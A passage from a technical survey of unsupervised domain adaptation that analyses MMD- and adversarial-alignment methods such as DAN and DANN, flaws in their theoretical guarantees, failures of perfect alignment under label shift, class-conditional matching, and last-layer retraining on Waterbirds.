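Both objectives add a penalty to a task loss, and the sum almost never has its minimum where the penalty is zero. Suppose that letting the source and target features differ by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the label loss by $a\delta$ and adds $\rho\delta^2$ to the penalty, as it would with a squared discrepancy. The total change is $-a\delta+\rho\delta^2$, which is lowest at

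$$\delta=\frac{a}{2\rho}.$$

A larger penalty weight shrinks the remaining difference, but no finite weight removes it unless the difference is useless for classifying the source ($a=0$). Raising the weight without limit doesn't solve the problem either, because a network that gives every picture the same features satisfies the penalty completely but classifies only one picture in 31 correctly if the classes are equally common. DAN's accuracy rises and then falls, as one would expect from this trade-off.

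Another reason is that each training step uses only a small batch of pictures. In a batch with 64 pictures from each domain and 31 equally common classes, chance alone leaves almost four classes out of each half. The two halves therefore show different objects, which affects the penalty along with the change of camera. Estimates of the MMD that take little compute add more noise. If two identical domains have a single feature that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the true MMD² is 0. With $\gamma=1$ and 64 draws from each, the estimate from groups of four has a standard deviation of 0.17. Comparing all pairs would reduce this to 0.02. Long and colleagues chose the noisier estimate because it is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel on average, and they attribute the lower accuracy of Tzeng's method to a biased estimate. Over thousands of steps the noise mostly averages out, so it probably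 obscures small discrepancies more than it prevents their removal.

In adversarial training, the feature extractor only has to fool the current domain classifier, which gets a limited number of updates on features that keep changing. A new classifier trained to convergence on the final features may find differences that the first one did not.

Shen and colleagues ran this check on networks trained with DANN. They trained new classifiers on the finished features to tell two domains apart, using pictures of the same class so that a difference in the mix of classes could not help. The classifiers' error was 13.6% on DomainNet and 18.0% on Living-17, a collection of animal photographs. Guessing would give 50%. The Living-17 error corresponds to a distance of 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2. Adversarial training had made the domains harder to tell apart than contrastive pre-training had (12.7% on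 Living-17), but the classifiers still did much better than guessing.

Adversarial training helped anyway. The table compares networks with and without it, all with the same strong cropping and recolouring of the training pictures.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without alignment | Accuracy with DANN |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of 12 transfers | 37.7% | 45.8% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% |
| Entity-30 (30 broad classes from ImageNet) | 52.5% | 57.5% |
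| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 57.4% | 55.2% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points on three of the four benchmarks, though the domains remained easy to distinguish in the two cases Shen and colleagues measured. On DomainNet, the stronger image alterations raised DANN's accuracy by 7.4 points, almost as much as alignment did. The remaining discrepancy therefore does not by itself explain the remaining error, and how well alignment appears to work depends partly on how the images were cropped.

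### The guarantee in the 2015 paper

Long and colleagues support their method with a theorem. In the notation used here, it is

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+2\,\mathrm{MMD}+C,$$

where the constant $C$ combines λ with a term for how complex the class of classifiers is. If $C$ were small, driving the MMD to zero would guarantee a low target risk.

The proof starts from the 2006 bound, which contains the H-divergence, and then tries to replace the H-divergence with the MMD. The text that carries the imprint of the 2015 conference proceedings ends this step with

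$$d_{\mathcal H}\le 2\,(1+\mathrm{MMD})+C_1,$$

where $C_1$ covers sampling error. Multiplied out, the right-hand side is $2+2\,\mathrm{MMD}+C_1$. But the H-divergence can never exceed 2, so this inequality holds for any two domains whatever and contains no information about them. To get from here to the theorem, the 2 has to go into $C$. The theorem then limits the target risk to something above 2, when no error rate can exceed 1.

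The stray 2 appears because the proof changes its loss halfway through. The H-divergence between two samples is $2(1-e)$, where $e$ is the sum of the best domain classifier's error rates on the source and target. For identical domains, the best possible $e$ is 1, so the formula correctly gives 0. The proof then replaces the error rates with a linear loss, which is $-\eta$ on a source example and $+\eta$ on a target example, where $\eta$ is the classifier's output. For identical domains, these two losses cancel, so the best total is 0 instead of 1, and the same formula gives 2.

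Deleting the 2 would not repair the theorem, because the result would be false. Suppose the source feature is always 0, with label 1, and the target feature is always 0.1, with label 0. Let the classifiers be thresholds, as in the twelve-point example. With $\gamma=1$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\sqrt{2-2e^{-0.01}}=0.14.$$

A cut between the two points classifies both domains correctly, so λ is 0. A cut far to the right labels every point 1, so its source risk is 0 and its target risk is 1. The repaired bound would limit the target risk to at most $0+0.28+0$. Thresholds can separate distributions that differ very little under a Gaussian kernel of this width, so the MMD cannot replace the H-divergence.

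A sound version has to restrict the models. By the definition of the MMD, the average of a function with norm $M$ differs between the domains by at most $M\cdot\mathrm{MMD}$. If the loss is smooth and obeys the triangle inequality, and the function that records how much two models of the class disagree never has a norm above $M$, the proof by Ben-David and colleagues goes through and gives

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+M\cdot\mathrm{MMD}+\lambda .$$

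In the example, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 between the two points needs a norm of at least $1/0.14$, or about 7, so $M\cdot\mathrm{MMD}$ is at least 1 and the bound holds. For a deep network nobody knows $M$, and it may be very large, because small changes in a feature can flip the answer. DAN's accuracy results do not depend on the theorem, but the method comes without a theoretical guarantee.

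Even the sound version does not justify treating λ as a constant. λ is a property of the classifiers that operate on the features, and alignment changes the features. If training merges two classes to hide the domain, every classifier on top of those features gets worse and λ rises. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) raises a similar objection to DANN, arguing that the theory of Ben-David and colleagues is insufficient to justify it. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that the target risk can be low only if some classifier does well in both domains, but their objective does not ensure that such a classifier remains available.

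Measurements suggest that λ, the joint error, does rise. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) measured both the proxy A-distance and the joint error, and found that DANN made the classes harder to separate and increased the joint error. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier experiment in which the best joint error was much higher on DANN's features than on those of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a likely mechanism. Transferable knowledge tends to lie in the few directions along which the features vary most, and adversarial training suppresses the other directions too heavily, including some that separate classes. One remedy penalises the strongest directions so that the rest regain some influence.

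*Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that the joint error may not stay small after the network transforms the features, but assumes that it does because nobody knows how much it usually grows. The next section covers the extreme case, in which alignment is perfect and the target risk is as high as it can be.

### Alignment methods in 2026

Office-31 is still in use. *VT-DUDA* (2026) tests on the same six transfers with a ResNet-50, but uses a diffusion model to generate labelled training images in the style of the target. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, averaged the published results of many adaptation methods for each pretrained network. They count 4,110 images in Office-31 rather than 4,652.

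| Source → target | ResNet-50 | Swin-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon → Webcam | 91.9% | 99.4% |
| Amazon → DSLR | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| DSLR → Amazon | 71.8% | 86.2% |
| Webcam → Amazon | 70.6% | 86.3% |

Before adaptation, a classifier using features from either ResNet-50 or Swin-Base, a vision transformer, can tell Amazon's pictures from those of either camera almost without error. The proxy A-distance is 2.00, the maximum, in all four rows. Yet the adapted ResNet-50 gets 90.5% from Amazon to DSLR and only 71.8% in the opposite direction. The distance between two domains is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this 19-point gap. Diniz and colleagues argue that moving from an easy domain to a hard one is more difficult than the reverse.

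A larger benchmark, Office-Home, has 65 classes in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and everyday photographs. The distance there is below its maximum, so it can vary. Over the six pairs of domains, the average distance before adaptation is 1.68 for ResNet-50 and 1.76 for Swin-Base, while the average accuracy after adaptation rises from 67.6% to 87.8%. The better pretrained network was thus about 20 points more accurate, even though its discrepancy was slightly larger. The two accuracy averages cover different sets of methods, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the difference in methods can hardly explain all of it.

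Across all four benchmarks and every pretrained network in the study, the proxy A-distance had almost no correlation with accuracy after adaptation (0.04). For the MMD the correlation was 0.37. The score that Diniz and colleagues propose ignores the overall distance between the domains. It takes each unlabelled target picture, finds the average feature vector of every source class, and compares the distance $d_1$ to the nearest one with the distance $d_2$ to the next:

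$$\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_2}.$$

A picture at distance 0.4 from the "mug" average and 0.5 from the "bottle" average scores 0.2. Averaged over the target pictures, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. The correlation was lower within single benchmarks, at 0.63 on Office-31 and 0.44 on a collection where many pictures show several objects. Adaptation changes the features, so distances measured beforehand could not have predicted accuracy perfectly. Still, whether target pictures fall clearly into one source class seems to matter more than whether the two domains look alike.

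Other researchers also attribute most of the recent progress to pretraining. Diniz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues in which networks with modern pretraining outperformed the best adaptation methods without using any target data. On modern networks, older adaptation methods did better than the newest ones, no method was best on every benchmark, and adaptation sometimes reduced accuracy.

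Some current methods no longer align the domains directly, because they work without the source photographs. In this setting, called source-free adaptation, a method receives only the unlabelled target pictures and a network trained on the source. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) reports 59.2% on Office-Home for an unadapted source network and 66.9% to 73.5% for nine source-free methods, none of which uses a model trained on images and text.

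Methods that use a vision-language model score higher on Office-31. *COSMO* (2026), a source-free method, averages 92.7% with one version of CLIP, tying the best earlier source-free result for that version, and 93.0% with a version that divides images into smaller patches. DAN averaged 72.9%, but it started from a much weaker network. Transfers to Amazon are the hardest of the six, as they were in 2015.

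## Perfect alignment with complete failure

The alignment penalties in the previous section never quite reached zero. Even if one did, so that source and target features had exactly the same distribution, a classifier on those features that made no source errors could still be wrong on every target input. Two groups working at the same time showed this. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with one variable, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) uses one with two.

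### One variable

In the example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. Source inputs have label 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs have label 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A rule that assigns label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and label 0 elsewhere is correct in both domains, so λ is 0 for the class of such interval rules.

Now let a network compute the feature

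$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0,\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0.\end{cases}$$

It slides both domains onto the stretch between 0 and 1, where each is spread evenly. Every measure of discrepancy is now 0, and no domain classifier can do better than guess. But label 1 belongs to the upper half of the stretch in the source and to the lower half in the target. At every feature value the two domains have opposite labels, so whatever a classifier answers there, it is wrong in exactly one of them. For every classifier $h$ on this feature,

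$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)=1,$$

and λ has gone from 0 to 1. A classifier that fits the source perfectly gets every target input wrong, and any improvement on the source is paid for in full on the target.

Other maps align the domains just as well. Suppose the network instead sends each target input $x$ to $2-x$, which reverses the order of the target inputs. The features are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, but now the upper half has label 1 in both. The table compares the two maps with the original inputs, on which the classifiers are interval rules.

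| | Half the divergence | λ | Target risk of a rule with no source errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 0.5 |
| Target slid into place | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target mirrored into place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original inputs the divergence is at its maximum, because an interval can contain all of the source and none of the target. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is therefore 1 for a rule with no source errors. Sliding the target onto the source reduces the divergence term from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1, so the bound stays at 1. Reflecting the target onto the source instead brings the bound to 0. The labelled source features and the unlabelled target features have the same distributions under both maps, so an alignment method has no data that would favour the reflection.

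### Two variables

In an example by Johansson and colleagues, a network can keep either a good feature or a bad one. Each input is a point $(x_1,x_2)$ in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. Source points are spread evenly over the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points over the other two. In both domains the label is 1 if $x_2>0$ and 0 otherwise, so this is a case of covariate shift. The network may keep only one coordinate as its feature, and a classifier then predicts 1 on one side of a threshold on that coordinate and 0 on the other.

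Each coordinate is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both domains, so both features are perfectly aligned. In the source, $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have opposite signs, and the rules "1 if $x_2>0$" and "1 if $x_1<0$" both make no errors. In the target, the two coordinates always have the same sign.

| Feature kept | Discrepancy | Source risk | Target risk | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
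| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The printed version of the example swaps an index and gives $x_2$ as the cause of the failure, which contradicts the example's definition of the label. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) restates the example with the correct indices.

In this example, one feature has the same distribution in both domains and determines the label in both. Johansson and colleagues show that even this is not enough for alignment or any other method, since the source labels and the target inputs are equally consistent with $x_1$ determining the label.

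Alignment succeeds when Wu and colleagues move all target points onto the vertical line $x_1=0$, with $x_2$ still spread from −1 to 1. Now $x_1$ is constant in the target but varies in the source, so only $x_2$, the right feature, can be aligned. They use this to explain why DANN does well on digits blended into colour photographs. The backgrounds have nothing in common with those of the plain digits, so only the shape of the digit can be aligned. This probably explains most of DANN's success, but DANN remained 19 points short of a network trained on labelled target digits, so alignment cannot have isolated the shape completely.

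### Why λ can only rise

The rise of λ in these examples is an instance of a general rule. Let $\phi$ be the map from inputs to features, $\mathcal F$ the class of classifiers that work on features, and $\mathcal H$ the class of everything the whole network could compute, that is, every classifier in $\mathcal F$ on top of every feature map the network allows. Write $\lambda_\phi$ for the joint error when $\phi$ is fixed. Johansson and colleagues prove that

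$$d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}(\phi(P_S),\phi(P_T))\le d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_\phi\ge\lambda .$$

This holds because fixing $\phi$ leaves only the classifiers that depend on the input through $\phi$, which form a subset of $\mathcal H$. Restricting to this subset cannot increase the divergence, which is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, or decrease λ, which is a minimum over classifiers.

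The rising distance in the review experiments doesn't conflict with this, because some linear classifiers on learned features can't be written as linear classifiers on words.

The proposition shows that the usual argument for alignment wrongly combines two valid bounds. One uses the divergence and λ of the whole class $\mathcal H$, which stay fixed during training. The other uses the divergence and λ for the current features, both of which change as the network trains. The usual argument takes the small divergence from the second bound and the fixed λ from the first. In the one-variable example, this gives an upper bound of $0+0+0=0$ on a target risk that is actually 1. The proposition doesn't determine how much λ rises in a real network, but the measurements of DANN's features mentioned in the previous section showed a substantial rise.

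Johansson and colleagues attribute the damage to maps that merge different inputs. In the one-variable example, the feature value 0.25 comes from the source input −0.75, with label 0, and from the target input 1.25, with label 1. The rule from input to label is the same in both domains, but the rule from feature to label is not, much as with the phishing emails and newsletters that a filter cannot tell apart. A map that never merges inputs avoids this problem, but it can't make two domains overlap if they share no inputs. Their bound on target risk therefore includes a term for the information lost in merging, which can't be observed without target labels. They conjecture that this term is smaller when the input can be reconstructed almost completely from the features, and suggest adding a penalty for poor reconstruction. This penalty wouldn't distinguish the two maps in the one-variable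 example, because the mirror image merges as many inputs as the slide.

Zhao and colleagues took a different route and replaced λ by the average difference between the source labelling rule $f_S$ and the target labelling rule $f_T$:

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)+\min\big\{\mathbb E_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb E_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

The new term depends only on the problem, not on the class of classifiers. For classifiers that answer 0 inside an interval and 1 outside, the new term and λ are both 1/2 on the original inputs of their example, so the two bounds are equal. They write that λ is 1 and that the new term therefore makes the bound tighter. But a classifier that answers 0 between −1 and −1/2 and 1 everywhere else makes no source errors and is wrong on half of the target, and no other classifier in the class has a lower combined error. Both bounds exceed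 1 because half the divergence is already 1.

### The limit that class proportions set

In both examples, half of the inputs in each domain have label 1. When the class proportions differ between domains, perfect alignment fails even without an unlucky choice of map. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ be the shares of inputs with label 1 in the source and the target.

1. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the answers of any classifier that works on them. It answers "positive" for the same share $q$ of inputs in each.
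2. A classifier that answers "positive" for a share $q$ when the true share is $\pi$ must be wrong on at least $|q-\pi|$ of the inputs. So $R_S\ge|q-\pi_S|$ and $R_T\ge|q-\pi_T|$.
3. Adding the two gives $R_S+R_T\ge|\pi_S-\pi_T|$, whatever $q$ is.

If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, and the features have identical distributions in both domains, a classifier's source and target risks add up to at least 0.40. A classifier that is perfect on the source must be wrong on at least 40% of the target, and one that labels 70% of inputs positive has a risk of at least 0.20 in each domain. In the Amazon reviews, about 8% of music reviews and 38% of software reviews are negative, so if the features had identical distributions for these two products, any sentiment classifier's risks on them would add up to at least 0.30.

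*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* proves the case with no source errors. In its example, half of the source pictures are cats and half are dogs, while 75% of the target pictures are cats. If the two domains are perfectly aligned, a classifier that makes no errors on the source can reach at most 75% accuracy on the target.

If the features are only partly aligned, the shares of positive answers can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the feature distributions, so

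$$R_S+R_T\ \ge\ |\pi_S-\pi_T|-TV(\phi(P_S),\phi(P_T)).$$

If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, a classifier that is right everywhere needs features whose distributions are at least 0.40 apart in total variation. Its answers can also be used to predict the domain. Guessing "target" for positive answers and "source" for negative ones is wrong for half of the source and a tenth of the target, an average error of 0.30, which corresponds to a proxy A-distance of 0.8. A penalty that pushes the distance below 0.8 must therefore introduce errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends adversarial alignment for tasks where some representation keeps the information about the label and discards only irrelevant information about the domain. Under label shift, no representation can keep all the label information and discard all the domain information, because the label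 itself carries information about the domain.

Zhao and colleagues published a weaker limit. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the amount of information, in bits, that one draw gives on average about which of two equally likely distributions it came from. It runs from 0 to 1, and its square root $d_{JS}$ behaves like a distance. Their theorem states that, if the labels differ at least as much as the features,

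$$R_S+R_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels})-d_{JS}(\text{features})\big)^2 .$$

When 50% of one domain and 90% of the other are positive, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.147, so with identical features the limit is about 0.07 instead of 0.40. It is lower because the proof uses several inequalities that are far from equalities at these values. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a limit based on total variation for the case where the domains are two groups of people and a predictor must give both the same rate of positive answers, and shows that this limit cannot be improved in general. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) proves a similar lower limit on the log loss, which holds even when a perfect classifier exists on the inputs. This limit is highest when the two groups are equally large,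 because with unequal groups a classifier can put most of its errors on the smaller one.

The theorem by Zhao and colleagues and the direct argument above also cover networks that compute source and target features with separate layers, since both depend only on the resulting distributions. But neither limit explains the one-variable example. The classes are balanced there, so both limits are 0, although the sum of risks is 1.

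### Digits

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by training DANN on three collections of digit images: MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, USPS, with 7,291, and SVHN, with 73,257 digits from house numbers. The proportions of the digits differ between the collections. They shrank all images to 16 by 16 grey pixels and used the same small network, with two convolutional layers, for four transfers between the collections.

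In all four, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They then increased the imbalance in two further experiments. In the first, they deleted 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and transferred to all of USPS. In the second, they kept only zeros and ones in both collections and deleted 70% of the zeros from MNIST. If the digits had been equally common beforehand, the rarer group would make up 23% of the source and 50% of the target in both experiments, and perfect alignment would force the source and target risks to sum to at least 0.27. Averaged over five random starts, target accuracy declined more steeply in these experiments.

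The steeper decline under a larger imbalance is the best evidence that class proportions are involved. The four original curves are weaker evidence because Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with equal proportions, and adversarial training is unstable enough that a network might drift from its best point for other reasons. Whatever the cause, in practice nobody can see the peak in target accuracy without target labels, and source accuracy does not show when that peak has passed.

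Johansson and colleagues varied the proportions more systematically. Their source was always the full MNIST dataset, and they removed one digit after another from the target. When the target was also MNIST, the remaining digits looked the same as in the source, so ordinary source training should have worked well. DANN got steadily worse as more digits were removed. When the target was the version of MNIST with photographic backgrounds, DANN helped while few digits were missing, but eventually did no better than a network trained on the source alone.

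They then froze DANN's features and fitted a new classifier on top with target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target digits. The features had therefore kept the information needed to tell target digits apart, and the classifier carried over from the source had failed. This does not imply a small λ, because λ requires one classifier to work on both domains at once. In the one-variable example, a classifier refitted with target labels would make no target errors, although λ is 1.

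### Matching within classes

An obvious repair is to compare the domains one class at a time. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call the goal generalized label shift. Features $Z$ satisfy it if

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every class } y.$$

This is the label-shift assumption applied to features instead of inputs, where it is easier to meet. Photographs of mugs look different from catalogue pictures of mugs, but their features might have the same distribution. The condition also allows a perfect classifier, because the outputs of a classifier that is always right satisfy it however much the class proportions differ.

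It also gives a guarantee that needs no λ. Within each class, a classifier on such features errs at the same rate in both domains. The risk in either domain is an average of these rates, so it is at most the highest of them, and

$$R_S+R_T\le 2\max_y \Pr_S[\text{error}\mid Y=y].$$

Labelled source data suffice to estimate the right-hand side. Whether the condition holds is another matter, since checking it takes target labels.

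The label-shift spam example from the first section meets the condition because the link rates stay at 60% for spam and 10% for wanted mail while the share of spam rises from 10% to 50%. For the filter that marks mail with a link, the guarantee limits the sum of the source and target risks to 0.80, and the actual sum is 0.13 + 0.25 = 0.38. The filter that delivers everything is the best one for the source but wrong on half of the new user's mail. Its guarantee is 2, which is uninformative because two risks can never add up to more than 2.

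Even features that match perfectly across domains within every class can lead to a bad classifier if training uses the source class proportions. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves this in general. It also proves that if the class proportions differ between domains and the features keep the classes distinguishable, no feature map can match both the overall distributions and the distributions within classes. For example, two distinct clusters mixed half and half have a different overall distribution from the same clusters mixed nine to one. Methods that try to match both therefore have conflicting objectives.

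What does suffice, they show, is matching within classes plus a correction of the proportions. Give each source example of class $y$ the weight

$$w_y=\frac{P_T(Y=y)}{P_S(Y=y)}.$$

If the features match within classes, the weighted source has the same joint distribution of features and labels as the target, so every classifier's weighted source risk equals its target risk. In the spam example, the weights are 5 for spam and 0.56 for wanted mail. Delivering everything has a weighted source risk of 0.50, while marking mail that contains a link as spam has a risk of 0.25, so training picks the link rule.

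The weights depend on the target's class proportions, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate without target labels by extending an older technique for ordinary label shift. Links appear in 35% of the new user's mail. If the share of spam is $s$, links should occur in $0.6s+0.1(1-s)$ of the mail, and setting this equal to 0.35 gives $s=0.5$. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of equations, in which the classifier's confusion matrix on the source replaces the 60% and 10%. Solving the system directly is numerically unstable, so they find the non-negative weights that fit it best, then align the target features with the weighted source features. They added this correction to three existing methods, including DANN. The corrected versions beat the originals, by a wide margin where the class proportions differed greatly.

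The weight estimate assumes that features already match within classes, which the weighted alignment is supposed to help achieve. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that alignment with the right weights produces this match if the features fall into separate regions, one for each class, and each class occupies the same region in both domains. In the one-variable example, each domain has two separate regions, but the classes have swapped places. The estimated weights are correctly 1 and 1 and the alignment is perfect, yet the classifier is wrong on every target input. Correcting the class proportions removes the limit from label shift but does not fix the failure caused by swapped classes.

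Wu and colleagues add that matching the two distributions may be the wrong goal. The feature that determines the label can be distributed differently in the two domains, even within a class, for example if people in one domain write their sevens differently. Forcing the distributions of such a feature to match distorts it.

### Asking only that the source cover the target

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* relaxes the requirement that the two distributions be equal. It requires only that no feature value be more than $1+\beta$ times as likely in the target as in the source, for some chosen $\beta\ge 0$. There is then no penalty for regions that contain source features but no target features. Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, and the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains. Positive features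 are 1.8 times as likely in the target and negative ones 0.2 times, so $\beta=0.8$ is enough to allow a perfect classifier. If the labelling rule on the features is also the same in both domains, the earlier bound for overlapping domains applies to the features with $M=1+\beta$, so a source risk of 0.05 leads to a target risk of at most 0.09.

Johansson and colleagues argue for the same change. They construct one pair of distributions in which the source covers the whole target and another in which it leaves a large gap. The maximum mean discrepancy, the penalty in DAN, is smaller for the second pair, although only the first allows reliable learning. Their measure counts only the excess target probability where the source has low density, and it gives 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

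The relaxed penalty improved accuracy under label shift and did about as well as the ordinary one without it. The 2019 paper acknowledges several remaining problems. $\beta$ has to be chosen without knowing the target's class proportions. Too small a value rules out a good classifier, and too large a value loosens the bound. Training may leave some target inputs outside the region the source covers, where the bound no longer applies. A network may also align the target positives with the source negatives and still satisfy the relaxed condition perfectly. Both coordinates of the two-variable example satisfy this condition with $\beta=0$. To exclude such cases, the paper assumes that the feature map is smooth, so that it cannot pull neighbouring inputs far apart, that the classes are well separated, and that the inputs within each class form a connected group across the domains. Like the smoothness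 assumptions behind the bounds discussed earlier, these concern the raw inputs, and the unlabelled data can provide only partial evidence for them.

### An exact account of the target risk

An upper bound can be loose, and it is then hard to say which of its terms is to blame for a failure. Wu and colleagues derive an equality instead. They take the best possible predictor on the source features, one that gives the true source probability of each label at each feature value, and score it with the log loss. Its target risk is exactly the sum of three terms:

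- the source risk;
- the conditional term, which collects the differences between source and target label probabilities at the same feature value, averaged over the target features;
- the covariate term, which is the change in the average uncertainty of the source labels when the target features replace the source features.

Suppose 1% of the labels in the two-variable example are flipped at random in both domains. With $x_1$ as the feature, the source risk is 0.06. The covariate term is 0 because the feature has the same distribution in both domains, but the conditional term is 4.50, so the target risk is 4.56, about eighty times the source risk. With $x_2$ as the feature, the conditional term is 0 and both risks are 0.06. As the label noise approaches zero, the target risk for $x_1$ grows without limit, even though there is no discrepancy between the feature distributions. The 2015 claim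 instead attributes unbounded risk to the discrepancy that networks fail to remove.

DANN's penalty acts on the covariate term but not the conditional one. The covariate term is at most the largest uncertainty about the source label at any feature value, multiplied by the total variation distance between the source and target feature distributions. If the features determine the label almost everywhere in the source, even a large distance adds little error through this term, provided both domains can produce the same feature values. This is another way to understand the Amazon reviews results, where errors fell as the distance grew.

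The conditional term cannot be measured with one labelled source and an unlabelled target. With several labelled sources, one can measure part of it by checking whether the same feature value goes with the same label in each. Invariant risk minimisation uses this idea to look for features on which a single classifier is the best one for every source. Wu and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, using two sources with different mixes of low and high digits. Accuracy on the test domain fell as the mixes grew further apart, because the method controls the conditional term but not the covariate one.

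They also construct a solution that satisfies every requirement of the method and still fails. Its features are the correct ones plus one extra number, which is 0 for every source input and 1 for every target input. A linear classifier can give this number any weight without changing its predictions on source inputs. With a large enough weight, it classifies every target input as positive, so its target risk is 1/2 if the target classes are balanced. More source data would not expose the flaw, because the extra number is 0 in all of the sources.

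## Birds and backgrounds: good features under a wrong last layer

In the previous section's last example, a network had the right features plus one extra number, and a bad weight on that number ruined its target predictions. Something similar happens in practice. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear in forest.

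| Training pictures | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training pictures right, but only 50% of the test pictures. The bird determines the label in both sets, so this is covariate shift when the input is the whole picture. When the input is only the background, it is conditional shift, because 85% of training pictures with water show a waterbird, while in the test set the background is unrelated to the type of bird.

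Average accuracy in the training mix mostly reflects the two large groups, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it fitted every training picture. On new pictures, its average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

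### Retraining only the last layer

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), trains the whole network to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It requires a group label for every training picture, and it fails if the network can fit the training set perfectly, because then no group has any training loss left to reduce. With ordinary settings, it reached 76.9% accuracy in the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised this to 84.6%, and stopping after one pass through the data raised it to 86.0%.

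Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried something cheaper in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced pictures.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. From held-out pictures, keep equally many from each of the four groups.
4. Train a new linear classifier on the frozen features of those pictures.

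They repeat the last two steps with ten random selections and average the resulting weights. The table compares this with ordinary training and with three methods that train the whole network to counter the imbalance. One of them, Just Train Twice, uses a first network to find difficult examples and gives them more weight when training a second network.

| Method | Worst group | Average, training mix |
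|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Whole network trained on equal-sized groups | 89.1% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary training, then a new last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The average fell by 3.9 points because the background is informative in the training mix. The new layer's lead over Group DRO is small, and the layer was trained on held-out pictures that Group DRO used only for choosing settings, so it is safer to call the two equal. They were also close on three other benchmarks. In a set of celebrity faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the pictures show blond men, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, against 88.9% for Group DRO. For toxic comments, it rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, against 69.9% for Group DRO. For pairs of sentences that may contradict each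 other, it rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, 3 points below Group DRO's 77.7%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested ordinarily trained networks on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained on the usual mix had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained without any birds on the wrong background, scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on grey pictures from the start reached 95.5%. These networks began with ImageNet weights, so they may have learned some of their bird features before training on Waterbirds.

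The features therefore contained the information needed to classify the target pictures, and most of the loss in accuracy came from how the last layer weighted them. The joint error λ of linear classifiers on these features is at most about 0.13, the sum of the retrained layer's error rates, because it misclassifies 5.8% of pictures in the training mix and at most 7.1% in the balanced one. According to the 2015 claim, poor transfer comes from the discrepancy that remains between the domains. The domains do differ here, but retraining the last layer improved accuracy without changing the features, and so without reducing the discrepancy.

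### The same features with different weights

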